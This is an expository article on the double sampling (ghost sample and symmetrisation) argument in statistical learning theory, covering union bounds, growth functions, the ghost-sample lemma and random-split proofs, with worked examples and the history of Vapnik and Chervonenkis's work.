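# The double sampling argument in PAC learning: ghost samples, symmetrisation and the step from a count of hypotheses to a generalisation guarantee

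## Why a low training error does not guarantee a low true error

The double sampling argument is a proof from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to limited data will also work on new data. A learning algorithm picks a rule because it fits the examples at hand. The argument shows that, under certain conditions, the rule will also do well on new examples, even when the algorithm had infinitely many rules to pick from. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked it out in Moscow in 1966. It is also called the ghost sample argument or symmetrisation, after two of its steps.

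### The learning problem

*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who wants to predict from a student's average homework grade whether the student will pass the final exam. The teacher has last year's homework grades and exam results. A simple kind of rule predicts a pass for every student whose average is at or above a threshold and a fail for everyone below it.

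In the general version, an example is an input (here a grade) together with a label, 0 or 1 (here fail or pass). A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The learner is the procedure that turns data into a hypothesis, and the class H is the set of hypotheses it may choose from. In the teacher's case, H contains one rule for each possible threshold. The training sample S consists of m labelled examples. The theory assumes that an unknown probability distribution D generates these examples independently, and that the same D generates the examples on which the rule will later be used. Seldin illustrates why the same D matters with a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Both are in English, but the model's accuracy may change dramatically.

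The true error of a hypothesis h, err(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new example from D. Its training error, err_S(h), is the fraction of the m training examples in S that h mislabels. The learner can compute the training error but not the true error, because D is unknown. The obvious strategy is to return a hypothesis in H with the lowest training error. A learner that does this is called an empirical risk minimiser (ERM). A hypothesis that makes no training errors is called consistent with S.

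A learning problem is realisable if some hypothesis in H has true error zero. Predicting exam results from homework is unlikely to be realisable, because some students with good homework fail. If we don't assume realisability, the problem is agnostic, and the learner can only hope to get close to the true error of the best hypothesis in H, which may be high.

The teacher's data might, by chance, contain only the strongest students, and no learning procedure can correct for that. Even a typical sample leaves details open, such as whether the right threshold is 61 or 62. The standard definition of successful learning, which grew out of a model Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, allows for both problems. A learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) for a realisable problem if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size m such that, given m or more examples, the learner returns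 a hypothesis with true error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S. In the agnostic case, the true error must be at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in H. The sample size m may depend on ε and δ but not on D, so the guarantee must hold whatever the source of the data.

### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose the teacher had settled on a threshold of 60 before looking at any data. Each training example then behaves like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability err(h), and the training error is the fraction of flips that come up that way. Probability theory has good tools for this. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the training error is too low by ε or more:

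P(err(h) − err_S(h) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²m).

The same bound holds for a training error that is too high, so the chance that the training error differs from the true error by ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). The exact probability of eight or more heads in ten flips of a fair coin is 56/1024, about 5.5%. Eight heads in ten is 0.3 above the expected one half, so Hoeffding's one-sided bound is e^(−1.8), about 16.5%, which is correct but loose. The bound falls exponentially with the number of flips, and for 80 or more heads in 100 it is e^(−18), less than one in 50 million.

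Chernoff's bound is better when the true error is small. In the form that matters here it measures the deviation as a proportion γ of the true error, with γ between 0 and 1:

P(err_S(h) ≤ (1 − γ)err(h)) ≤ e^(−γ²·err(h)·m/2).

If h has a true error of 5%, the probability that it mislabels at most 2.5% of 1,000 examples is at most 29% by Hoeffding's inequality and at most 0.2% by Chernoff's bound. Chernoff's bound is tighter here because the number of training errors varies less when the true error is 5% than when it is 50%, and Hoeffding's inequality does not take this into account. The probability that h makes no errors on m training examples is exactly (1 − err(h))^m, so no inequality is needed in that case.

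### What choosing does to the estimate

None of this applies to a hypothesis that the learner picked after looking at S. If you flip one fair coin ten times, the chance of ten heads is about one in a thousand. If you flip a thousand fair coins ten times each, the chance that at least one of them shows ten heads is 62%. Someone who concludes that such a coin is biased makes the same mistake, because the one-in-a-thousand chance applies to a coin chosen before the flips.

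Dekel and Andrew (2011), in *Finite Hypothesis Classes*, lecture notes from a course on learning theory, identify two problems with the training error of the ERM hypothesis. First, it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the true error, because the learner selected the hypothesis for its low training error. Second, the errors on different training examples are no longer independent, because the i-th example may influence which hypothesis the learner returns, and therefore whether the j-th example counts as an error. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence and bounds deviations from the true mean, so both problems prevent its use here.

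Seldin describes a university with 2m students and a learner that must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class H contains every assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, so after a sample of m students, some hypothesis in H has zero training error. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and on those the hypothesis does no better than a coin toss, so its true error is about 1/4 at best. This remains true for larger m if the university grows in proportion.

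This mistake is easy to make, even for professionals. In the summer of 1965 Vapnik and Chervonenkis had to review a paper by Ya. I. Khurgin and his student Loginov. Using Chebyshev's inequality, a weaker relative of Hoeffding's, the paper concluded that about 300 observations bring a learner within 10% of the best achievable error and about 10,000 within 1%, whatever the class of rules. Chervonenkis (2015) recounts the dispute in *Chervonenkis's Recollections*. Khurgin argued that the estimate held for any single rule and therefore for all of them at once. Chervonenkis replied that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis at random in Moscow may be one in 100,000, but it is much higher in a venereal clinic, which is also in Moscow, and that looking for the best rule is like a trip to the clinic.

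Khurgin's "therefore" is a mistake because it switches the order of "for each hypothesis" and "for most samples". For each hypothesis, most samples are representative, but it doesn't follow that most samples are representative for every hypothesis at once. Each hypothesis has its own small set of misleading samples, and if the class is rich enough, those sets can together include every sample. They do in the birthday example, where every possible sample is misleading about some hypothesis in H.

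### Adding up the failures in a finite class

The solution is to prove the stronger statement about all hypotheses at once. The guarantee then covers whichever hypothesis the learner returns, however it was chosen. For a finite class, the union bound is enough. By this bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Start with consistent hypotheses. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error is greater than ε. A fixed bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. So the probability that any of them survives the sample without an error is less than

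|H|e^(−εm).

If m is at least (1/ε)ln(|H|/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every consistent hypothesis in H has true error at most ε. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had this bound in 1963, by Chervonenkis's account. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, the 1989 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues that brought Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work into PAC learning, gives the bound with the same short proof.

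In the agnostic case there may be no consistent hypothesis, so the bad event for h becomes a gap of more than ε, in either direction, between its training error and its true error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds that event by 2e^(−2ε²m) for one hypothesis, and the union bound gives

2|H|e^(−2ε²m)

for the class. Setting this equal to δ gives m = ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²). Suppose the bad event does not happen, and write h* for the hypothesis in H with the lowest true error. The true error of the ERM hypothesis is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of h*, because the ERM minimises training error, and the training error of h* is at most err(h*) + ε. So, as Dekel and Andrew show, the ERM hypothesis is within 2ε of the best in the class. That last step never uses the finiteness of H. It works for any class, once somebody has proved a uniform bound for it.

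With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the two formulas give these sample sizes:

| Hypotheses in H | Examples needed so that every consistent hypothesis has true error at most 0.05 | Examples needed so that every training error is within 0.05 of the true error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 1,060 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 2,442 |
| 1,000,000 | 369 | 3,823 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 507 | 5,205 |

A class of a million hypotheses needs about four times as much data as a class of one, because the required sample size depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. The values in the right-hand column are larger because their formula contains 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

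The bound is also consistent with the birthday example. The class there has 2^(2m) members, so the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to the sample size. The one-sided version of the bound is therefore at least √(ln 2), about 0.83, at every sample size, which is well above the example's gap of 1/4.

Still, the union bound is loose because it adds the probabilities of the bad events as if they never overlapped, while similar hypotheses tend to be misleading on the same samples. Thresholds of 61.0 and 61.1 disagree only on students with grades in between, yet the bound adds both probabilities in full.

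### Infinitely many rules, finitely many patterns

The teacher's class has a threshold for every real number, so |H| is infinite. Both bounds are then infinite too, and an infinite upper bound on a probability is uninformative. Rounding the thresholds to, say, one decimal place would make the class finite again, but the guarantee would then depend on the rounding. Vapnik and Chervonenkis faced this problem from 1963 to 1966. They could handle the finitely many linear rules on binary inputs, but wanted a bound for linear rules on continuous inputs that depended only on the number of dimensions. Their colleague Tsypkin, who believed the continuous case had been settled long ago, told them to stop talking to him about finite sets of rules.

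Counting every hypothesis in a class often gives too loose a bound, even when the class is finite. Blumer and colleagues give the example of linear rules on n binary inputs. The logarithm of the number of these rules grows like n², so for fixed ε and δ the finite-class bound requires on the order of n² examples. The kind of analysis that double sampling makes possible requires only about n.

A special argument works for some infinite classes. Blumer and colleagues consider the concept of a man of "medium build", which they define by a range of weights and a range of heights, and so by a rectangle in the plane. Their learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This always lies inside the true rectangle, so it can only be wrong near the four edges. We can mark off a strip with probability ε/4 along each edge. If the sample hits all four strips, the error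 is less than ε, and the probability that it misses at least one is at most 4(1 − ε/4)^m. So (4/ε)ln(4/δ) examples suffice, or 480 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, although there are infinitely many rectangles. But the proof is specific to these rectangles, and Blumer and colleagues point out that it is not clear how to adapt it to circles, half-planes or even tilted rectangles.

A general method starts from the ways a class can label a finite set of points. Suppose three students have grades 52, 61 and 78. A threshold of 40 labels them 1, 1, 1; a threshold of 55 labels them 0, 1, 1; 70 gives 0, 0, 1; and 90 gives 0, 0, 0. No threshold gives any other labelling. For example, 1, 0, 1 would require passing the weakest student and failing the middle one. A hypothesis's pattern on a fixed set of points is the list of labels it gives them. On n distinct points, a threshold rule's pattern depends only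 on how many points lie below the threshold, which can be any whole number from 0 to n. So the infinitely many threshold rules produce only n + 1 of the 2^n possible patterns.

This is the mirror image of the first example in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971). The paper's second example is at the other extreme. The class of all open subsets of an interval produces all 2^n patterns on any n distinct points, so it can overfit in the same way as in the birthday example. Most classes of practical interest are somewhere in between. Straight lines through the origin of a plane, with one side labelled 1 and the other 0, produce at most six of the eight patterns on three points. The growth function Π(n) of a class is the largest number of patterns it can produce on any n points.

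The training error of a hypothesis depends only on its pattern on S, but we can't replace |H| in the union bound with the number of patterns on S, which is m + 1 for the teacher with m students. Hypotheses with the same pattern can have different true errors. Suppose that grades are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that students pass exactly when their average is 65 or higher. Thresholds of 65 and 77 give the same pattern on the three students above, and neither makes a training error, but the true error is 0 for the first and 0.12 for the second. A pattern on S therefore has no single true error, so the event "this pattern is misleading" isn't yet well defined.

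Picking one representative rule for each pattern does not repair this, because the patterns, and the groups of rules that share them, come from S. The union bound adds up probabilities of events that can be listed before the draw, and here the list appears only afterwards. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a representative picked using S, just as it does not apply to the coin with ten heads. Seldin's intuition for counting patterns is that the data only discriminate between groups, so a choice within a group, which the data do not influence, adds no bias. This is good motivation but not a complete proof, because the edges of each group are themselves sample points. For example, a learner that always returns the highest consistent threshold would return 78 here because one student happened to have that grade.

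### The proof in outline, and its origin

The double sampling argument avoids both difficulties by comparing the training error with the error on a second sample instead of with the true error. This ghost sample S′ consists of m examples drawn from D independently of the first sample, and it is never actually collected. A hypothesis with a low training error and a high true error will probably do badly on the ghost sample too, so it is enough to show that a large gap between the errors on the two samples is unlikely. The two samples can equally be produced by drawing 2m examples and then splitting them at random into two halves. In any split, a hypothesis's errors on the two halves depend only on its pattern on the 2m points, and the finite list of patterns is fixed before the split. For any single pattern, a random split is very unlikely to put nearly all the errors in the ghost half. A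 union bound over the patterns finishes the proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the logic of the finite-class proof, with the counting done on a random finite set.

Chervonenkis arrived at the ghost sample through a simpler argument about a single held-out point. In June 1966 he was studying a method that separates two classes of points by a hyperplane, which is determined by only a few of the training points, the support vectors. If we set aside one of l + 1 points and train on the other l, the method can misclassify the held-out point only if that point would have been a support vector of the full set. By symmetry, this has probability at most n/(l + 1), where n is the dimension of the space. He and Vapnik had been looking for a bound like this, which did not require a finite set of rules. Vapnik thought it so simple that it would be embarrassing to publish,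 and it stayed unpublished until their 1974 book. The argument replaces the whole population with a test sample of one point. If the test sample is instead as large as the training sample, we only need to consider how the rules classify 2l points. They can do so in only finitely many ways, so the earlier argument for finitely many rules applies again. Chervonenkis recalls that the growth function dates from the same day.

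Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1968), in *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events*, announced the results in a three-page note in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The journal lists the note as received on 6 October 1967, but Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, date its submission exactly a year earlier. According to Bottou, in *In hindsight*, the note sketches the proof of the uniform bound in some detail but states without proof the combinatorial theorem that limits how fast the number of patterns can grow, probably for lack of space. Western mathematicians noticed at once, and Richard Dudley opened a 1969 review with the words "the following very interesting results are announced". The 1971 paper gave the full proofs and showed that the probability that some hypothesis has a gap of more than ε is at most 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/8),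 provided that m is at least 2/ε².

Both papers predate PAC learning. Blumer and colleagues connected them to it, first in a 1986 conference abstract and then in the 1989 paper. They took the argument from Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and from a simplified version by David Haussler and Emo Welzl, and specialised it to consistent hypotheses, which reduces the dependence of the required sample size on ε from roughly 1/ε² to roughly 1/ε. They also proved a converse. Apart from trivial cases, and under some technical conditions, some method can learn a class in Valiant's sense, from a sample whose size does not depend on D, exactly when there is a largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern. That number is the class's VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

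## The ghost sample: replacing the true error with the error on a second sample

The first step of the double sampling argument replaces the true error of a hypothesis with its error on the ghost sample. The two errors can differ by chance, so we need to know how often they are far apart and how much the replacement weakens the guarantee.

In the earlier example, students pass exactly when their average is 65 or higher, and a threshold of 77 has a true error of 0.12. With probability 0.88^40, about 0.6%, none of the 40 students in S has an average between 65 and 77, and the threshold then makes no training errors. If the teacher collected another 40 students, this threshold would get 4.8 of them wrong on average, and the chance of at least two errors would be 96%.

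### The lemma for consistent hypotheses

Let B be the event that some hypothesis in H has a true error above ε and yet makes no errors on S. This is the event that could mislead a learner who returns a consistent hypothesis. Let C be an event about both samples: some hypothesis in H makes no errors on S and at least εm/2 errors on S′. The lemma is that, for m ≥ 2/ε,

P(B) ≤ 2P(C).

Blumer and colleagues prove it in the appendix to their 1989 paper, treating the two samples as if they were drawn one after the other.

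1. Draw S. If B happens, at least one hypothesis in H is consistent with S and has a true error above ε. Pick one such hypothesis by any rule that uses only S, and call it h_S.
2. Draw S′. Because S′ is independent of S, h_S is, as far as S′ is concerned, a hypothesis fixed in advance. Its number of errors on S′, which we can call X, behaves like the number of heads in m flips of a coin that comes up heads with probability p = err(h_S). Since p is above ε, the average of X is above εm, and the probability that X is at least half of εm is at least 1/2.
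3. If X is at least εm/2, then C has happened, because h_S itself is a hypothesis with no errors on S and at least εm/2 errors on S′.

So for every S on which B happens, the probability of C over the draw of S′ is at least 1/2. Averaging over S gives P(C) ≥ P(B)/2, which proves the lemma.

The definition of C leaves out the true error. Blumer and colleagues also require the hypothesis in C to have a true error above ε, as h_S does. Dropping that requirement cannot make C less likely, so the inequality still holds, and whether C happens depends only on the 2m labelled examples.

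### Where the factor 1/2 comes from

Step 2 requires the ghost sample to fail, meaning that X is below εm/2, with probability at most 1/2. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity lies t or more from its mean by its variance divided by t². X has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p), which is at most mp. Since p > ε, a failure puts X more than mp/2 below its mean. The probability of failure is therefore at most mp/(mp/2)² = 4/(mp), which is less than 4/(εm) and so at most 1/2 when m ≥ 8/ε.

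Ngo (2011), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theorem and the Double Sampling Trick*, uses Chernoff's bound instead. With γ = 1/2 it gives a failure probability of at most e^(−εm/8), which is 37% at m = 8/ε. Neither inequality works all the way down to 2/ε, so Blumer and colleagues check the range between 2/ε and 8/ε case by case with the exact binomial formula. For ε = 0.05 and a hypothesis whose true error is right at 5%, which is the hardest case, the numbers are:

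| Size of S′ | Errors needed on S′ | Failure probability by Chebyshev, at most | By Chernoff, at most | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2 | above 100% | 77% | 39% |
| 80 | 2 | 100% | 61% | 8.6% |
| 160 | 4 | 50% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 400 | 10 | 20% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

The exact probability is highest just after m = 2/ε = 40, because the number of errors needed jumps there from one to two.

A sharper inequality therefore makes the lemma hold for smaller m and reduces the factor 2. If the ghost sample fails with probability at most f, the proof gives P(B) ≤ P(C)/(1 − f). With 400 examples, the exact formula reduces the factor from 2 to 1.004.

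Neither improvement helps much. In the realisable case the complete argument gives the bound 2Π(2m)2^(−εm/2). The factor 2^(−εm/2) halves with every 2/ε additional examples, so removing the leading factor 2 saves only about 2/ε examples. For ε = 0.05 that is about 40 of the several hundred the teacher needs for a useful guarantee.

The condition on m doesn't restrict the final result either. If m is below 2/ε, then 2^(−εm/2) is above 1/2, so the bound 2Π(2m)2^(−εm/2) is larger than Π(2m), which is at least 1. The bound then holds trivially, because no probability exceeds 1. Even the stricter condition m ≥ 8/ε doesn't restrict the teacher's result, because with 160 examples Π(2m) is 321 for threshold rules and the bound is still about 40.

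### The lemma for a gap between training and true error

Without realisability, H may contain no consistent hypothesis, so B becomes the event that the training error of some hypothesis in H differs from its true error by more than ε. C becomes the event that the errors of some hypothesis in H on S and S′ differ by at least ε/2. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that P(B) ≤ 2P(C) if m ≥ 2/ε².

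If B happens, we use S to pick a hypothesis h_S whose training error is more than ε from its true error. We then draw S′. If the error of h_S on S′ is within ε/2 of its true error, the errors on the two samples must differ by more than ε/2. For example, let ε be 0.05, and let h_S have a training error of 10% and a true error of 17%. If its error on S′ is between 14.5% and 19.5%, it differs from the training error by at least 4.5 percentage points, more than the 2.5 the lemma requires.

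A single example contributes a variance of at most 1/4, so the error on S′ has a variance of at most 1/(4m). By Chebyshev's inequality, it is more than ε/2 from the true error with probability at most

(1/(4m))/(ε/2)² = 1/(mε²).

This is at most 1/2 when m ≥ 2/ε², which means m ≥ 800 for ε = 0.05. At m = 800 Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 50% on the failure probability, but the actual probability is about 15% even for a true error of one half, where the variance is largest. At m = 4,000 Chebyshev's bound is 10% and the two-sided Hoeffding bound is 1.3%. Hoeffding's bound is worse at m = 800, where it is 74%, because it starts from 2 and has not yet fallen far.

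This condition on m also drops out of the final result. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound for the whole class is 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/8). At m = 800 and ε = 0.05, that is about 3.1 times Π(1,600), or roughly 5,000 for the teacher's thresholds. Even for a class with only one pattern, the bound does not fall below 1 until m reaches 4,437.

The exchange also works in reverse, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this later in the same paper to show when uniform guarantees are impossible. If no hypothesis has a gap above ε on either sample, then no hypothesis has errors on the two samples that differ by more than 2ε. The samples are independent, so the probability that some hypothesis has errors that differ by more than 2ε is at most 1 − (1 − P(B))², which is at most 2P(B). Replacing the true error with the error on the ghost sample therefore changes ε and the probability only by constant factors.

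### Keeping more of the gap

Usually only training errors that are too low matter. In that case B is the event that err(h) − err_S(h) is above ε for some h, and S′ fails only if its error is too far below the true error, which is less likely than a large deviation in either direction. Seldin uses Hoeffding's one-sided inequality, which requires e^(−mε²/2) ≤ 1/2, or m ≥ 1.39/ε². *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) uses the one-sided Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which requires only m ≥ 1/ε².

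All these versions lose half of the gap, because they allow the error on S′ to fall short of the true error by up to ε/2. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) makes a more valuable change that keeps the whole gap. It uses the probability that the error on S′ is at least as high as the true error. When this happens and the true error exceeds the error on the first sample by more than ε, the error on S′ does too.

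The probability that a binomial count reaches its average can be below 1/2. If a coin comes up heads slightly more than half the time, the average number of heads in two flips is slightly above one. Reaching the average then takes two heads, which has probability only slightly above 1/4. Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Tight Lower Bound on the Probability of a Binomial Exceeding its Expectation*, proved that this is the worst case, in that the number of heads in m flips reaches its average with probability above 1/4 whenever the probability of heads is above 1/m. Vapnik had stated this without proof, and several later papers had relied on it. Greenberg and Mohri searched the machine learning and statistics literature for a complete proof and found none.

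The condition "above 1/m" is necessary. If a hypothesis has a true error of 1/(100m), reaching the average means making at least one error in m examples, which happens with a probability of about 1%. In the lemma the true error is above ε, so m ≥ 1/ε is enough. The different versions compare as follows:

| Inequality used for S′ | Gap it covers | Smallest m | For ε = 0.05 | Factor in front of P(C) | Gap left between S and S′ |
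|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | either direction | 2/ε² | 800 | 2 | ε/2 |
| Hoeffding, two-sided | either direction | 2.77/ε² | 1,110 | 2 | ε/2 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | training error too low | 1.39/ε² | 555 | 2 | ε/2 |
| Chebyshev–Cantelli | training error too low | 1/ε² | 400 | 2 | ε/2 |
| Greenberg and Mohri | training error too low | 1/ε | 20 | 4 | ε |

The last row is best, despite its larger factor. The probability that a random split produces a given gap falls exponentially in the square of the gap, so doubling the gap multiplies the exponent by four, and the final guarantee needs about a quarter as much data. Having a factor of 4 instead of 2 only adds ln 2 to a logarithm. For this reason, Leboeuf and colleagues consider it hardly worthwhile to reduce the 4, which could at best become a 2.

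The factor is smaller than 4 for particular values of m and the true error. *An Elementary Analysis of the Probability That a Binomial Random Variable Exceeds Its Expectation* (2017) gives a lower bound that depends on both. For 400 examples and a true error between 5% and 95%, the bound is about 0.41, which gives a factor of 2.4. Leboeuf and colleagues tighten the result further by letting the ghost sample have a size other than m.

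### Why the hypothesis must come before the ghost sample

In every version, h_S depends only on S. The calculation for S′ treats the errors of h_S as independent flips of one coin, which is right only if S′ had no influence on the choice of h_S. MLweb's *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* states that its chosen hypothesis depends only on the training sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and Blumer and colleagues, use Fubini's theorem to hold S fixed and average over S′ first.

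The rule can pick any hypothesis that makes B happen as h_S. MLweb picks the hypothesis with the largest gap. An infinite class may have no largest gap, only gaps that approach a limit. The proof in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) therefore picks a hypothesis whose gap is close enough to the limit.

The coin-flip calculation can fail if the choice of hypothesis depends on S′. In the birthday example, H contains every assignment of "even" and "odd" to student ID numbers. Suppose the university has 10m students. If we see only S and pick the hypothesis that is right about every student in S and wrong about everyone else, its true error is at least 90%, and it will be wrong about roughly 90% of the students in S′. If we see both samples and pick the hypothesis that is right about every student in either sample and wrong about everyone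 else, its true error is still at least 80%, but it makes no errors on S′. The calculation would put the probability of this at no more than 0.2^m, yet it happens every time.

The lemma still holds in this example, because the hypothesis we picked using only S belongs to H and its errors on S′ are enough to make C happen. But a proof is invalid if it applies the coin-flip calculation to a hypothesis picked with the help of S′.

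This involves the same switch that Khurgin made. Each hypothesis with a high true error also has a high error on S′ with probability at least 1/2. It does not follow that, with probability at least 1/2, all such hypotheses have a high error on S′ at once. That would be a uniform guarantee for the whole class on S′, which is the kind of result the double sampling argument is supposed to establish, so assuming it would make the proof circular. The lemma avoids this because it needs only one hypothesis to have a high error on S′.

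On the other side of the inequality, the hypothesis may depend on both samples. C happens if any hypothesis in H has the right numbers of errors on S and S′, whether or not someone could have named it after seeing only S. This is safe because it only makes C more likely. Leboeuf and colleagues write this step as an inequality between a supremum and an expectation. For a fixed S, it amounts to

sup_h P(h does badly on S′) ≤ P(some h does badly on S′),

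where both probabilities are over the draw of S′ and h ranges over the hypotheses that do well on S. The two sides can be far apart, as with the thousand fair coins, where ten heads in a row is rare for any particular coin but likely for at least one of them. The final bound loses some of its tightness here.

### What the exchange achieves

The event B depends on the labels that hypotheses give to every possible input, because the true error does, whereas C depends only on their labels at the 2m points of the pooled sample. Thresholds of 65 and 77 caused trouble earlier because they had the same pattern on S but different true errors. If no student in either sample has a grade between 65 and 77, these thresholds make the same errors on both samples, so either both make C happen or neither does. We can therefore find out whether C has happened by checking one hypothesis for each pattern on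 the pooled sample, which takes at most 2m + 1 checks for the teacher's class. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, stress that this reduction is possible only after the true error has been replaced by the error on a second sample.

The lemma places almost no conditions on H. If H is uncountable, C must have a well-defined probability, and *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that a weaker technical condition than recent work had imposed is enough for this. The lemma holds even for the class in the birthday example, where B is certain to happen, and it correctly implies that P(C) is at least 1/2. So the ghost sample alone does not show that learning works. That also requires an upper bound on P(C), which comes from the random split of the pooled sample.

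## The random split when the chosen hypothesis makes no training errors

The event C from the lemma happens when some hypothesis in H makes no errors on S and at least εm/2 errors on S′. To bound its probability, we use the fact that both samples come from the same distribution. If a rule is wrong about four of twenty students across the two samples, it is a coincidence if all four are in the ghost sample. The probability of this coincidence does not depend on D.

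### Drawing the pool first and splitting it afterwards

We draw all 2m examples in S and S′ independently from D, so every ordering of them is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. We can therefore shuffle the examples before assigning the first m to S and the rest to S′ without changing the probability of any event. This makes drawing S and then S′ equivalent to drawing a pool of 2m examples and splitting it at random into two halves.

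Blumer and colleagues write this out with permutations. There are (2m)! ways to reorder the cards. C has the same probability after each reordering, so P(C) also equals the average of these (2m)! equal probabilities. Changing the order of the averages gives

P(C) = the average, over pools, of the fraction of orderings of the pool for which C happens.

If this fraction is at most q for every pool, then P(C) is at most q whatever D is, because D only determines which pools are likely. Schapire and Noarov (2019) make this step explicit in *COS 511*, lecture notes from a course at Princeton.

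Once we fix the pool, each hypothesis has a fixed set of errors on it, and the split only decides which half each error goes to. This solves the problem with counting patterns on S alone, because the split is still random after the pool has determined the list of patterns.

### All the errors in one half

Take a single pattern with k errors on the pool. If k is below εm/2, this pattern cannot make C happen, because there are too few errors for the ghost half. Otherwise C requires all k errors to be in the ghost half. The errors are equally likely to occupy any k of the 2m positions, and (m choose k) of the (2m choose k) possible sets of positions lie entirely in the ghost half. The probability is therefore

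(m choose k)/(2m choose k) = m/(2m) · (m − 1)/(2m − 1) · … · (m − k + 1)/(2m − k + 1) ≤ 2^(−k) ≤ 2^(−εm/2).

Each factor in the product corresponds to placing one error. The first error lands in the ghost half with probability 1/2. If it does, m − 1 of the remaining 2m − 1 positions are in the ghost half, which is less than half, and the fraction keeps falling with each further error placed there. So each of the k factors is at most 1/2. If k is greater than m, one of the factors is zero, because the errors do not fit into one half.

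With m = 10 and k = 4, the product is 10/20 · 9/19 · 8/18 · 7/17 = 210/4845, or about 0.043, which is below the bound of 2^(−4) = 0.0625.

A cruder argument fills the training half instead. Abernethy and Liu (2015), in *PAC Guarantee for Infinite Sets and Growth Function*, treat the errors as red balls and the correct predictions as blue ones. As long as no red ball has come up, each ball drawn for the training half is red with probability at least k/(2m). All m draws are therefore blue with probability at most (1 − k/(2m))^m. For k ≥ εm/2 this is at most e^(−εm/4), while 2^(−εm/2) is about e^(−0.35εm), so the ball argument needs about 39% more data for the same probability. The three values compare as follows:

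| Size of each half, m | Errors in the pool, k | Exact probability that all are in the ghost half | 2^(−k) | Ball argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.3% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00054% | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| 400 | 10 | 0.092% | 0.098% | 0.65% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.000075% | 0.000095% | 0.0040% |

The bound 2^(−k) is far from the exact value only when the errors make up a large part of the pool, as in the second row. With 400 examples and ε = 0.05, the smallest relevant k is 10, and the bound is about 6% too high.

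All of this concerns one pattern. Because the pool has finitely many patterns, a union bound over them limits P(C).

### Swapping within pairs

Most modern lecture notes use a different random split. We pair the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example, flip a fair coin for each pair, and swap the two examples on tails. Both members of a pair come independently from D, so the swaps do not change the probability of C. We now hold both samples fixed, so only the m coins are random.

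Schapire and Rao (2019), in *COS 511*, consider one hypothesis that makes k errors on the two halves combined. If it is wrong about both members of some pair, one of these errors ends up in the training half whichever way the coin falls, so the probability of a training half without errors is 0. Otherwise the k errors are in k different pairs, and the training half has no errors only if k independent coins all send their errors to the ghost half, which has probability exactly 2^(−k). If k is below εm/2, the ghost half cannot have the required εm/2 errors, so the probability of that happening together with an error-free training half is 0.

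The step does not depend on anything about learning. Princeton's *Hint on HW#5, problem 1c* (2019), from the same course, gives a version for two arbitrary sequences of m bits. After random swaps between them, the probability that one sequence has no 1s and the other has at least k is at most 2^(−k).

The two arguments give different numbers for m = 10 and k = 4. The permutation argument gives 0.043, and the swap argument gives either 0.0625 or 0, depending on whether any two errors share a pair. To reconcile them, we can shuffle the pool into random pairs before flipping the coins, as in the course notes *Lecture 11*. The errors are in four different pairs with probability

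(10 choose 4) · 2^4/(20 choose 4) = 3360/4845 ≈ 0.69,

because there are (10 choose 4) ways to choose the four pairs and two possible positions within each. Multiplying 0.69 by 0.0625 gives 0.043. The permutation argument is thus the average of the swap argument over all ways of pairing up the pool. In the second row of the table, ten errors have to occupy ten different pairs, which happens for only 0.55% of the pairings, and this is why the exact value there is so far below 2^(−10).

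### What each split keeps fixed

The permutation argument fixes only the pool, which for m = 10 leaves 184,756 possible training halves. The swap argument also fixes the pairs, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes of the coin flips. Its bound is somewhat looser because it must hold for the worst pairing.

In return, the coins are independent. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, explains that if we fix only the pool, the positions of the errors depend on one another. In the example with four errors, the second error goes to the ghost half with probability 1/2 on its own, but with probability 9/19 if the first one is already there. This dependence is harmless when we can count the splits exactly, but Hoeffding's inequality in its usual form requires independent terms. Fixing the pairs restores independence, so the inequality applies even to hypotheses that make some training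 errors. Harvey also considers drawing S and S′ independently from the pool, which would make the examples independent too. But the two samples would then usually leave out some of the pool and repeat other examples, so this is a different experiment.

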